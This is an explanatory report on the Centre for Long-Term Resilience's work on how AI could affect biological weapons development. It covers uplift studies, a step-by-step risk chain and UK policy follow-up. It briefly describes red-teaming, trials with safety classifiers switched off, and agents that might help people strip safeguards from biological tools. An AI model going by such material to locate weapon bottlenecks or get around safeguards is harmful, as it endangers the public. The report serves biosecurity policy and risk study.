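# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience on AI and biological risk

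## CLTR and the question it set out to answer

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent think tank in Whitehall, the part of London where the British government has its main offices. It studies extreme risks, which its *About* page defines as "high impact threats with global reach". It works mainly on pandemics, natural or engineered, and on several ways in which powerful AI could go wrong. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also fit the definition, but CLTR leaves them to others. Since 2023 it has also studied its two main subjects together, asking whether AI could make biological weapons easier to develop or more harmful and, if so, what a government should do about it, given that the same technology is speeding up medical research.

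Cassidy Nelson leads CLTR's biosecurity work. Before joining, she worked as a public health doctor in Australia, consulted for the World Health Organization and co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to CLTR's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risk, reported that by July 2026 she was Director of Biosecurity Policy and sat on the European Commission's scientific panel under the EU's AI Act. Sophie Rose, a former disease modeller, wrote the early papers on AI with Nelson.

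CLTR's papers are the part of its work that outsiders can see. Much of the rest consists of workshops, briefings and reports for officials. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work* (2024) reports that between March and May the biosecurity team published a policy paper, commented on a draft of the international scientific report on AI safety, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee and took part in a roundtable with the technology secretary. The risk management team sent the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, six commentaries on its draft risk assessments. CLTR describes this as lending government "extra hands".

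It is hard to tell from outside how much difference the extra help makes. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile for potential donors, credits the think tank with influencing UK policy, including the 2023 biosecurity strategy. But the profile makes the case for donating and does not trace particular clauses of the strategy back to CLTR. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a grant of £4 million over three years, with a promise to match up to £3 million more from other donors. CLTR is independent of government and political parties, but this large funder already counted advanced AI and pandemics among its priorities.

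### Two kinds of AI

"AI" is too broad a term for the question CLTR was asking. A chatbot that explains a laboratory protocol and a model that proposes a new protein's structure have different makers and users, and someone intending harm would want them for different reasons. Most of the field now uses a distinction that Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, drew in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) between large language models (LLMs) and what he named biological design tools. LLMs are the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and they learn mainly from text. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents.

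CLTR prefers a wider term, biological tools (BTs). In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe these as "narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data". Design tools are one family of BTs. Others only make predictions, such as what shape a protein will take.

Sandbrink worries that LLMs could enable more people to attempt harm. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that failed to produce a working biological weapon even though a virologist with a doctorate ran the programme. One proposed reason is that the virologist misunderstood basic facts about the agent he was working with. Unlike a search engine, an LLM can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. Later models might coach someone through laboratory work, and later still direct laboratory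 robots, so that a small group could do what once took a large team.

Whether any of this matters depends a good deal on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down. Sandbrink argues that a chatbot mostly can't teach the muscle memory of bench work, but it might supply the undocumented tweak that makes an experiment succeed, because somebody could put that into words. He adds that chatbots could also lead to harm just by making the work look easier, since more people may then try it and one of them may succeed.

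The worry about design tools is that they could increase the maximum harm skilled people can do. Natural pathogens may be subject to evolutionary trade-offs that a designer could avoid, so the worst engineered agent might be worse than anything in nature. States might also reconsider weapons they once set aside. The United States kept the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because it feared harming its own side, and a more predictable weapon would weaken that reason for restraint. Many existing controls rely on lists of known agents, so they are less useful against an agent that resembles nothing on the list.

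With neither LLMs nor design tools, only a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm. LLMs alone would spread existing capabilities to more people, while design tools alone would increase what the most capable actors can do. Sandbrink is most concerned about the combination, which would put those greater capabilities within reach of more people.

He acknowledged that the risks were "still largely speculative" in 2023 and that the design tools of the time could design only fairly simple proteins with a single function. He also thought the line between the two categories could shift. Design tools might lower barriers too if their designs began to work without laboratory testing, and LLMs with extra training on biological data might become the best design tools.

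That second prediction has held up well. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for the leading AI developers, covers general-purpose models that plan, use outside software and carry out long scientific workflows by themselves. Their users may never need to learn how the specialised tools work. Even so, the older vocabulary is still in use. When the Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened experts and congressional staff, several participants spoke of LLMs making knowledge available to more people, and others of biological tools raising the ceiling for sophisticated actors. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025) also uses both phrases, but for the combined capabilities of AI and biology in general. Lower barriers and a higher ceiling are now probably best read as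 two effects, either of which could come from one system.

In 2023, governments had strong practical reasons to distinguish LLMs from BTs. A handful of companies trained the most capable LLMs, at great expense, and most kept control of access to them, so officials had only a few firms to ask about what those models could do. BTs came from university groups as well as companies, and their developers often released them openly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and all that anyone needs to run it), other people can remove any restrictions, and nobody can recall the copies. LLMs also offer the most help to novices, while BTs offer the most to trained scientists. Smith and colleagues concluded that BTs would probably need interventions of their own, and much of CLTR's later work builds on that conclusion.

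### The terms of the debate

Nearly all the research at issue is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm, and this makes it hard to police. For example, Rose told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that, up to a point, the questions of someone planning misuse sound like those of a PhD student, and a model has trouble telling them apart (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

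Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. If a chatbot gives a correct answer that the user could have found online in ten minutes, the uplift is close to nil, however alarming the answer looks. Sandbrink criticises a well-known classroom exercise for lacking this comparison. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking LLMs about pandemic agents and got a worrying amount of information, but no second group tried the same task with only the internet, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Rose told the Lords committee that studies by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had found AI not particularly helpful for planning an attack. She thought live help with failing experiments might matter more, since a novice in the lab usually has to find a senior colleague to ask. Those studies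 date from April 2024 or earlier, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

An evaluation is a direct test of what a model can do. Some evaluations are automated sets of questions and tasks. In others, called red-teaming, people probe the model by hand to see whether they can get harmful help from it. CLTR's *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* (Smith, Rose and colleagues) contrasts evaluations with assessments that draw on published literature and expert opinion.

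Synthesis screening happens outside the AI model. Anyone who wants to turn a digital design into a physical agent needs genetic material, and many laboratories buy theirs from companies that make DNA and RNA to order. Screening means that these companies check both the order and the customer. Because the check comes between the computer and the laboratory, it can catch a dangerous order regardless of which kind of AI, if any, was involved. Sandbrink called a mandatory baseline "very effective". When Rose gave evidence, screening was voluntary in the UK. Members of an industry consortium had promised to do it, but companies had no shared definition of a dangerous sequence or a legitimate buyer. Some companies had told CLTR that they would welcome a legal requirement, since screening costs money and firms that skip it can undercut those that don't.

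### The UK's plan of June 2023

The British government already had a plan for biological threats when CLTR took up the AI question, and CLTR had helped to shape it, at least as one contributor among others. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), or BSS, was published on 12 June of that year and replaced a 2018 version. It aimed for the UK to be, by 2030, a world leader in responsible innovation and resilient to the whole range of biological threats, including pandemics, drug-resistant infections, crop pests, laboratory accidents and deliberate attack. The government grouped its response under four headings (understand, prevent, detect and respond) and set fifteen outcomes. It promised a lead minister who would report to Parliament, a Biosecurity Leadership Council to link officials with industry and universities, and a "Biothreats Radar" to bring together data on emerging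 threats. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes the radar as now in operation.

The funding figure attached to the strategy was £1.5 billion a year. It comes from *Dowden*, a UK Government press release named after Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister who launched the strategy. The headline points call the money an "unprecedented investment", but the text below describes it as "spending now more than £1.5 billion each year", which could easily be a total of existing budgets. In the same release, Nelson welcomed the strategy and asked for sustained resources to carry it out.

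Within days, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) published a fuller reply, *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, written jointly with researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and with Piers Millett of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. They had contributed to the strategy through the Cabinet Office's open call for evidence and then in a series of roundtables with the officials drafting it.

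Rose and colleagues welcomed many of the government's decisions. It had settled who was in charge and had added outside scrutiny, which CLTR had recommended in 2021. It had also committed itself to surveillance that could detect unknown as well as known pathogens, to regular exercises and to the new leadership council. Rose and colleagues note that many of these commitments reflect their own earlier recommendations. This is consistent with Founders Pledge's account of CLTR's influence but doesn't prove it, because anyone could respond to the call for evidence, and after Covid-19 the government had its own reasons to want clearer leadership and better surveillance.

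They said it was unclear whether the £1.5 billion was new money. They argued for treating such spending as insurance, and pointed to the £376 billion that the government expected Covid-19 to cost it eventually. That equals about 250 years of spending at £1.5 billion a year.

Their main criticism was that it would be hard to hold anyone to the strategy. Its fifteen outcomes had lead departments and a rough order of work but no specific milestones, which Rose and colleagues wanted by September 2023. Rose was still asking for them when she appeared before the Lords committee ten months after the launch. Pressed for an example, she suggested that the government could at least say by mid to late 2024 which areas of responsible innovation it meant to lead in.

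They also found the strategy thin on responsible innovation. The government wanted the UK to set an example to the world but had written little about how it would choose its domestic rules. In the BSS, for example, ministers said only that measures on synthesis screening "could include incentivising DNA sequence and customer screening", along with requirements for benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Rose and colleagues asked for a formal commitment to pursue regulation of both the machines and the companies that sell DNA. With only an incentive, a reluctant supplier could still choose not to screen, and a person with bad intentions would look for such a supplier.

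Their response mentions AI only once, in a parenthesis, as an example of how fast technology is changing. The BSS covers AI in more detail, with a passage on its convergence with the biosciences, which mentions new security risks, and an admiring case study of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. But neither document distinguishes LLMs from BTs or discusses which steps towards a weapon AI might make easier.

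CLTR's attention shifted quickly after that. In April 2024 Rose told the Lords committee that she had spent most of the past year on synthesis screening and the risks where AI meets the life sciences. The first substantial product was an October 2023 report on AI and the development of biological weapons. Nelson and Rose introduced it in *Report launch*, where they warned against both overstating the threat and failing to recognise it.

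## CLTR's map of where AI could affect weapon development

In the October 2023 report *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, Nelson and Rose tried to make a general worry about AI and weapons more specific. They broke weapon development into steps, from malicious intention to deliberate release, and looked at how AI tools could affect each one, especially tools with specialised life sciences capabilities. They saw this as a starting point for finding places to intervene and comparing ways to reduce the risk.

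Looking at each step of weapon development separately helps avoid both mistakes CLTR warned about. A chatbot that answers biology questions well may be less alarming than it seems once you ask which step its answers complete and how many remain. But a modest-looking tool may deserve a lot of attention if it eases the one step that has stopped most people.

Nelson and Rose also sorted BTs by what each kind can do, how mature that capability is, and which uses might carry a high risk of misuse. A tool may have an alarming purpose but barely work, or be very reliable but of little use to someone who wants to cause harm. They wanted to identify the capabilities most worth monitoring, so that governments could write targeted rules without stifling other research. CLTR and RAND Europe later scored individual tools using similar criteria.

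### Why the steps multiply

Nelson had worked on the reasoning behind such a chain three years earlier with Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) summarises the steps. Someone forms a malicious or reckless intention, has an idea for a biological agent, turns the idea into data such as a genome, makes a live agent from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it.

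All six steps have to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here each p is the chance of getting through a step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded.

The numbers in this example are invented and don't estimate any real risk. Suppose an attempt has a 0.5 chance of success at four of the steps and a 0.1 chance at the other two. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600. If AI raises one of the 0.1 steps to 0.3, the total triples to 0.001875. If AI instead makes one of the 0.5 steps certain, the total only doubles, to 0.00125, even though the chance at that step rises by 0.5 rather than 0.2.

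This happens because the total is multiplied by the ratio of a step's new chance to its old one. Help with a step that has a 0.5 chance of success can at most double the total, while help with a 0.1 step could multiply it by up to ten. Small gains also compound, so if AI raised all six chances by a fifth, the total would almost triple. Defenders can use the same arithmetic, since halving the chance of success at any one step halves the total.

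Sandberg and Nelson also considered who would carry out an attack. They assumed that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve as the actor becomes more powerful. Under these assumptions, successful attacks are more likely to come from powerful actors when there are many steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 amateurs for every state programme, that each makes one attempt, and that the chance of success at each step is 0.1 for an amateur and 0.9 for the state. With six steps, you'd expect 0.001 successes from all the amateurs together and about 0.53 from the state. With two steps, those figures become 10 and 0.81. So if AI let people skip steps, it could change who is most likely to cause harm as well as how likely harm is.

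Montague (2023) reads Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that weak actors together make up most of the danger. That seems too strong, because in their model the weak overtake the powerful only as the number of steps falls. Montague also notes their qualification that the conclusion about who poses the greatest threat might not hold if one step is much harder than the others. Having more weak actors doesn't increase the danger if none of them can complete that step.

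### Limits of the model

Sandberg and Nelson's model multiplies the success rates of the steps as if they were independent. In practice they aren't, because someone skilled enough for one hard step is probably skilled enough for another. Suppose that one attempt in ten comes from experts who always manage both of the hard steps in the example, and the other nine come from people who never manage either. The average success rate at each step is still 0.1, but the chance of passing both is also 0.1, ten times the 0.01 that multiplying the averages gives. AI could link the steps in a similar way, since a person who has learned to get good help from a chatbot at one step can use it again at the next.

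Real planning also doesn't follow a neat sequence. Paskov, Lee and colleagues at RAND make this caveat in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026) about a chain that incorporates Nelson and Rose's steps. They use the chain to think about how to test AI agents (LLMs that carry out long tasks by themselves). People planning an attack may change course or go back and try again. Retries matter a lot, since ten independent tries at a step with a 10% chance of success give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

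The most serious problem is that nobody knows the probabilities, or even which step is the bottleneck. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) has a simple framework that gives each step one probability with AI and another without it, and discusses why this still doesn't tell a biorisk manager what to do. If you're wrong about which steps are hard, you'll also be wrong about which AI capabilities matter most. Nelson and Rose's map is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for calculating risk.

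### The early evidence and the sceptics

Peppin and colleagues reviewed what researchers had measured by December 2024 and found it unimpressive. They found only four published red-teaming studies of LLMs, including the classroom exercise with no comparison group. RAND randomly assigned 45 people to teams with either the internet alone or the internet plus an LLM, then scored their attack plans. The teams with an LLM did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not fully describe its methods. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies.

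They add that getting information is only an early step. Even if an LLM improves someone's plan, that person still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and no study had connected better information to success at the later steps.

They were similarly doubtful about BTs. The tools performed unevenly even on their intended tasks, good training data was expensive and often proprietary, and using the tools well took expertise. This suggested that the risk came mainly from states and other sophisticated users. Peppin and colleagues knew of no case of anyone using a BT to cause real harm. They concluded that harm from AI in biology was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but said that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

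Some of the group worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which sell LLMs, and so had a commercial interest in the answer. Others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. A fairer criticism of the paper is that small studies can easily miss a real effect, so a finding of "no significant uplift" is weak evidence that there was none.

They agree with CLTR about a good deal. They want researchers to analyse the whole chain instead of testing models' biological knowledge in isolation, and to pay more attention to specialised tools. They also cite later work by Rose for the view that the risk from BTs lies mainly with skilled users. The two sides disagree mostly about how much evidence governments should have before putting resources into the problem.

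Six months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) took the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Using examples of models' guidance, they argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, and they called for benchmarks based on the tasks that someone would have to complete. RAND published both this paper and the study of 45 people, so its researchers evidently didn't all agree. But guidance that looks good to an expert may still be of little use to a novice, and the only way to find out is to test novices in a laboratory.

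### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and could retry as often as they liked.

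The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Very few people finished. Four of the 77 with LLMs did (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Even that gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and more people with LLMs than without reached each of 21 of those steps.

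They also pooled the data from all the tasks using a statistical model they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but no benefit is still plausible.

Under the chain model, if a 1.42-fold gain applied independently to three tasks, the chance of finishing all three would rise almost threefold. The completion rates show no such increase, but with only nine finishers, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish. They calculate that, with the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

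Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because it's easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, people using LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

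The trial also didn't require participants to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a novice could complete the whole process alone, and also against using their results as an estimate of the worst case with frontier models. Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, calls it a snapshot of mid-2025 capabilities and wants such studies repeated regularly.

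That warning matters more with each new generation of models. The models' mistakes, such as incorrect genetic sequences, partly held the LLM group back, and newer models may not make them. The novices also often couldn't recognise a bad answer or didn't know what to ask next. More practice with LLMs might help with that, as might models that need less steering. The trial can't show how far either change has gone since August 2025.

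Tests of the models themselves provide some evidence of a different kind. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that the leading LLMs now match or beat human experts in areas such as virology troubleshooting, and that results like these have led to stronger protections for some models. But neither a high score nor a developer's decision to add protections measures how many more novices would succeed in a laboratory, so these results don't contradict Hong and colleagues.

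### What AI agents have changed

Peppin and colleagues wrote about LLMs that mostly answered questions and BTs that people had to operate themselves. They mentioned that agents might direct automated laboratories, but knew of no public experiments on this. Since then, LLM agents have begun to do computer-based biology that once required experienced biologists, according to *ABC-Bench*, a set of tests for such agents. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguished well between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

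One RAND team tested the step from digital design to physical DNA. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's summary of the work, describes how the team asked agents built on eight models to design DNA for a laboratory machine to make. The older models consistently made an error that would have ruined the result, while the three newest reliably passed every check, including expert review. The team also had DNA made from one agent's design for a harmless fluorescent protein, and it worked in bacteria. Four of the models refused every request involving an influenza sequence, but the team hadn't seriously tried to get around the refusals and cautioned against relying on them.

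This is real progress at one step, on the kind of problem where models had fallen short for the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial. It doesn't show how much the whole process has changed, because that depends on how hard the step was to begin with.

Agents also weaken the argument that BTs are dangerous only when experts use them. Lee and colleagues tested agents built on seven frontier models, first on choosing the right BT for a job and then on running one. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a certain function. All did worse on questions set in a realistic design scenario, but these were different questions, so the drop is hard to interpret. The agents could run the two BTs the team studied more closely, but most couldn't do so consistently, and more biological detail didn't reliably help. Models with private weights often refused the riskier requests or were blocked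 by content filters.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make BTs easier for non-experts to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents could also increase the risk by helping more people remove a BT's safeguards and by speeding up the creation of new BTs aimed at harmful capabilities. If so, Nelson and Rose's map would need to show what the two kinds of AI can do together at each step, as well as what each can do alone.

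Lee and colleagues did all their work on computers and didn't test whether any protein their agents designed would function. Testing this would require laboratory work, which carries its own risks when the protein is dangerous. This is partly why BTs are so hard to evaluate.

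## What CLTR asked the UK government to do, and what followed

By early 2024 the British government had a system for testing frontier models but nothing comparable for BTs. It had hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, which focused on the risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI. CLTR says its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, attended the first day. The government had also set up AISI, and the leading AI companies had volunteered to let AISI test their models before release and to address any problems it found.

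In CLTR's 2024 policy paper, James Smith, Rose, Richard Moulange and Nelson addressed the tools this arrangement left out. They wanted AISI to regularly review the whole range of BTs, using scientific and professional literature and expert opinion. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI, would lead the work.

CLTR also wanted AISI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, to fund and carry out research on technical safeguards. These might block a BT from producing harmful sequences, block inputs about pathogens with high pandemic potential, or limit some capabilities to certain users. Nobody yet knew how well they would work in different kinds of tool. Doing the research early would give officials options ready to use when the reviews found a risk.

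CLTR's remaining request was for DSIT to write guidelines on responsible development. BT developers would at first commit to these voluntarily, while officials looked into other ways to encourage compliance.

Smith and colleagues didn't ask for regulation, because they thought nobody understood the risks or the remedies well enough to decide what a law should cover. Rose also told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 30 April 2024 that the understanding of the risks was "too premature to do anything that looks like regulation currently", though she said the risks might eventually justify it. Until then, she wanted AISI to check capabilities periodically so that officials could see where the risk was growing. The recommendations were therefore partly groundwork for a possible law, since the reviews could show which tools it should cover and the safeguards research could show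 what it might reasonably require.

### Why CLTR preferred assessments to tests

In a companion post, Smith and colleagues explained why they recommended reading about a tool instead of running it, even though AISI was already testing frontier models directly.

One is that BTs differ too much for a common test. Most chatbots take text and return text, so the same questions can go to many of them. BTs have different inputs, outputs and internal designs. A test of protein design is useless for a genome assembly tool, which doesn't design proteins. Each test would also need specialists who can run the tool properly.

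The government could save effort by testing only the riskiest BTs, but it would first have to identify them. BT developers are so scattered that it's hard to predict which will produce the next tool that needs testing.

Officials also use computing power to decide which general-purpose models deserve attention, because models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable. This works less well for BTs. Smith and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold-2, a version of DeepMind's protein structure predictor, which took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a much higher threshold for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. Their developers had to report their plans and safety measures to the US government only if training took more than 10²³ operations:

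10²³ ÷ (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 33

One of the world's best-known BTs used about 3% of the computation that would have triggered a report. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, John Halstead's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, lists only three publicly known models that seemed to exceed the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

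The AlphaFold-2 example shows that computing power is a poor way to find leading BTs, but it doesn't show the same for dangerous ones. Nobody suggests that AlphaFold-2 should have been on a list of threats. Halstead calls it an open question how well computation tracks capability and risk in BTs. To answer it, someone would have to rate many tools for risk and compare the ratings with the computation each tool used, which is a good argument for the kind of assessment CLTR proposed.

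Smith and colleagues thought the threats were too poorly understood for officials to choose tools by the harm they might enable. Different BTs help with different steps of the risk chain, and it was unclear which steps hold people back most. That probably also depends on who is using the tool. Someone with few resources may gain most from a tool that makes known work cheaper, while a well-funded programme may gain more from one that helps with new designs.

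Their last objection is that the tests can be dangerous. To find out whether a BT can do part of the work of making a weapon, testers may have to do that part themselves, and other people can learn how to do it from a written test. Halstead adds that testers of a chatbot mostly want to know whether it can give a novice information that experts already have, whereas testers of a BT may need to know whether it can produce harmful information that nobody has yet. They might have to make the result and study it in a laboratory to be sure.

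Smith and colleagues wanted the assessments to determine where testing was needed. Suppose an assessment covers ten kinds of BT and finds two that look high-risk. For one of them, officials can make a decision based on the literature and expert advice, so nobody runs any tests. For the other, they need more evidence, so a team red-teams a few of the tools. If the team gets harmful results, it can use what it learned to build an automated test for later models. If a later model gets a worrying score, the red-teamers could then examine related capabilities.

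This reserves the expensive and risky work for cases where it could change a decision. Officials can also start without knowing which BTs are most dangerous, because each assessment costs little enough that they can cover a wide range of tools.

### Problems with relying on published evidence

A literature review of this kind usually comes too late to affect the tool it describes, because by the time someone has written about a BT, its developers may have published the weights. When AISI tests a frontier model before release, the company can still fix what AISI finds. A literature review of BTs mainly helps with later tools of the same kind, and much less with tools that do something new.

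Reviewers can also miss abilities that nobody has documented. Developers usually report how well a tool does the job they built it for, and few have a reason to measure how well it would do a harmful one. If they find something alarming, they may choose not to publish it. Halstead expects much of the research on misuse to remain unpublished or heavily redacted. The literature could then have the least information on the tools that matter most. Interviews with experts can fill some of these gaps, but the experts may not have tried the harmful uses either.

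Peppin and colleagues found that research on the risk itself was also thin in 2024. Reviewers who depend on those studies can't draw much firmer conclusions than the studies support. They can still notice when a type of tool is improving quickly, which may be enough to justify a closer look.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the US government's AI testing centre directly test the leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from other agencies and from AI safety institutes abroad. A government laboratory could keep its methods and results secret, which would partly address CLTR's worry about spreading dangerous knowledge. But it would still have to choose which tools to test, and secrecy would not remove the risks of the experiments themselves.

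AI agents have changed the practical side of this choice since 2024. Smith and colleagues thought BTs were hard to evaluate partly because running them takes so much skill. Lee and colleagues found that agents can now run some BTs, though unreliably, so this should gradually become less of an obstacle to testing. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several BTs across a whole project, from planning to automated laboratory work. An assessment that rates each BT separately could underestimate what an agent can do with several of them. AISI could check for this by giving frontier models BTs to use in its existing tests.

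For the voluntary guidelines to work, research groups in many countries would all have to follow the same norms, and Halstead doubts that they would. Most of these groups release their tools openly, so he concludes that if governments ever decide BTs need certain safeguards, they will probably have to require them by law. Even then, some developers might move to a country without such a law.

Smith and colleagues described voluntary commitments as a first step, so the disagreement is partly about how long to rely on them. Halstead agrees with CLTR that governments should begin with regular assessments based on published literature, and he credits CLTR with the point. His support isn't fully independent, since Moulange, Nelson and Smith all commented on drafts of his analysis. He also thinks governments should keep the assessments private, because even a summary of published work could draw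 attention to dangerous information.

His other immediate proposal is mandatory synthesis screening, which doesn't depend on BT developers cooperating. But screening would have to improve along with the tools to catch designs unlike any known agent. CLTR didn't include screening among its three recommendations on BTs, but Rose told the Lords committee that making it mandatory would be valuable.

### What the government has done since

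The government has published the most about frontier models, which AISI was already testing when CLTR wrote its paper. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), ministers said the UK could now continually test how far advanced AI might help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They also said they had worked with companies on the thresholds at which those companies would act. AISI then published a report in December 2025 on trends in frontier AI, including its abilities in biology, and the government plans a second.

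Neither that implementation report nor its July 2026 successor mentions a regular assessment of BTs. One may still exist, because a footnote in both reports explains that some work must stay secret for national security. Halstead wrote that AISI was supporting some work on BT risks, though it had published little about this work. But there is no public sign that the government adopted CLTR's main recommendation.

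Neither implementation report lists a programme to develop technical safeguards for BTs. The UK Government says UKRI has updated its statement on research that people could misuse, and the statement sets expectations for everyone UKRI funds. That could help influence British academics, who may ignore a voluntary code but still need grants. However, it wouldn't reach developers abroad, and the government's summary doesn't mention BTs.

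The implementation reports don't mention DSIT's guidelines for BT developers either. The government has instead issued guidance for organisations that hold genomic data and for those that make or buy synthetic DNA and RNA. The 2026 report does mention BTs, but as tools the government itself uses. The UK Health Security Agency has tools that examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and predict which bird flu strains might infect people.

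CLTR's best-documented connection to a government decision is on synthesis screening. The UK Government reported that DSIT published voluntary screening guidance in 2024 on the recommendation of its Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. The panel was the leadership council promised in the BSS, under a new name. A member of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee said she believed that Rose and her fellow witness, Piers Millett, sat on the council, and neither corrected her. Millett said the council had been advising on screening.

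So CLTR was probably one of several contributors to the advice that led to the guidance, but Rose had wanted a legal requirement. The government said in 2025 that it could make the guidance statutory if necessary. A year later, it had surveyed how many organisations were following the guidance and gave itself another twelve months to decide whether to legislate.

Ministers have also moved closer to legislating on AI and biology. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AI should be regulated "at the point of use" and that existing laws covered chemical and biological incidents (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By July the UK Government planned to "scope options to legislate", including on dual-use risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities". That wording could cover both BTs and LLMs.

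Scoping options is far from passing a law, and Keir Starmer's government, which made the plan, has since ended. The plan goes further than CLTR's 2024 paper, in which Smith and colleagues wanted assessments first so that legislators would know which tools to cover. If the government has no such assessment, it will face the problem they described when it tries to define the scope of a bill.

It's difficult to credit CLTR with the change, because many others were also asking for action. Nelson signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* alongside researchers and former officials from several countries. They called for technical guardrails and for national and international rules, according to NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks*. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* urged ministers to speed up the BSS and introduce robust safeguards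 around DNA synthesis. AI was also improving quickly during this period, which gave officials a reason to act even without anyone's advice.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest new commitment came on 24 October 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government promised £100 million for an independent non-profit laboratory that will use frontier AI against biological threats. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

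Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share of the headline figure of up to £300 million contains no cash. Credits are useful to a laboratory that needs a lot of computation, but they won't pay salaries or buy equipment. Stan also notes that the government hadn't named a director, a site or a start date. Nor had it said over how many years it would spend its own £100 million.

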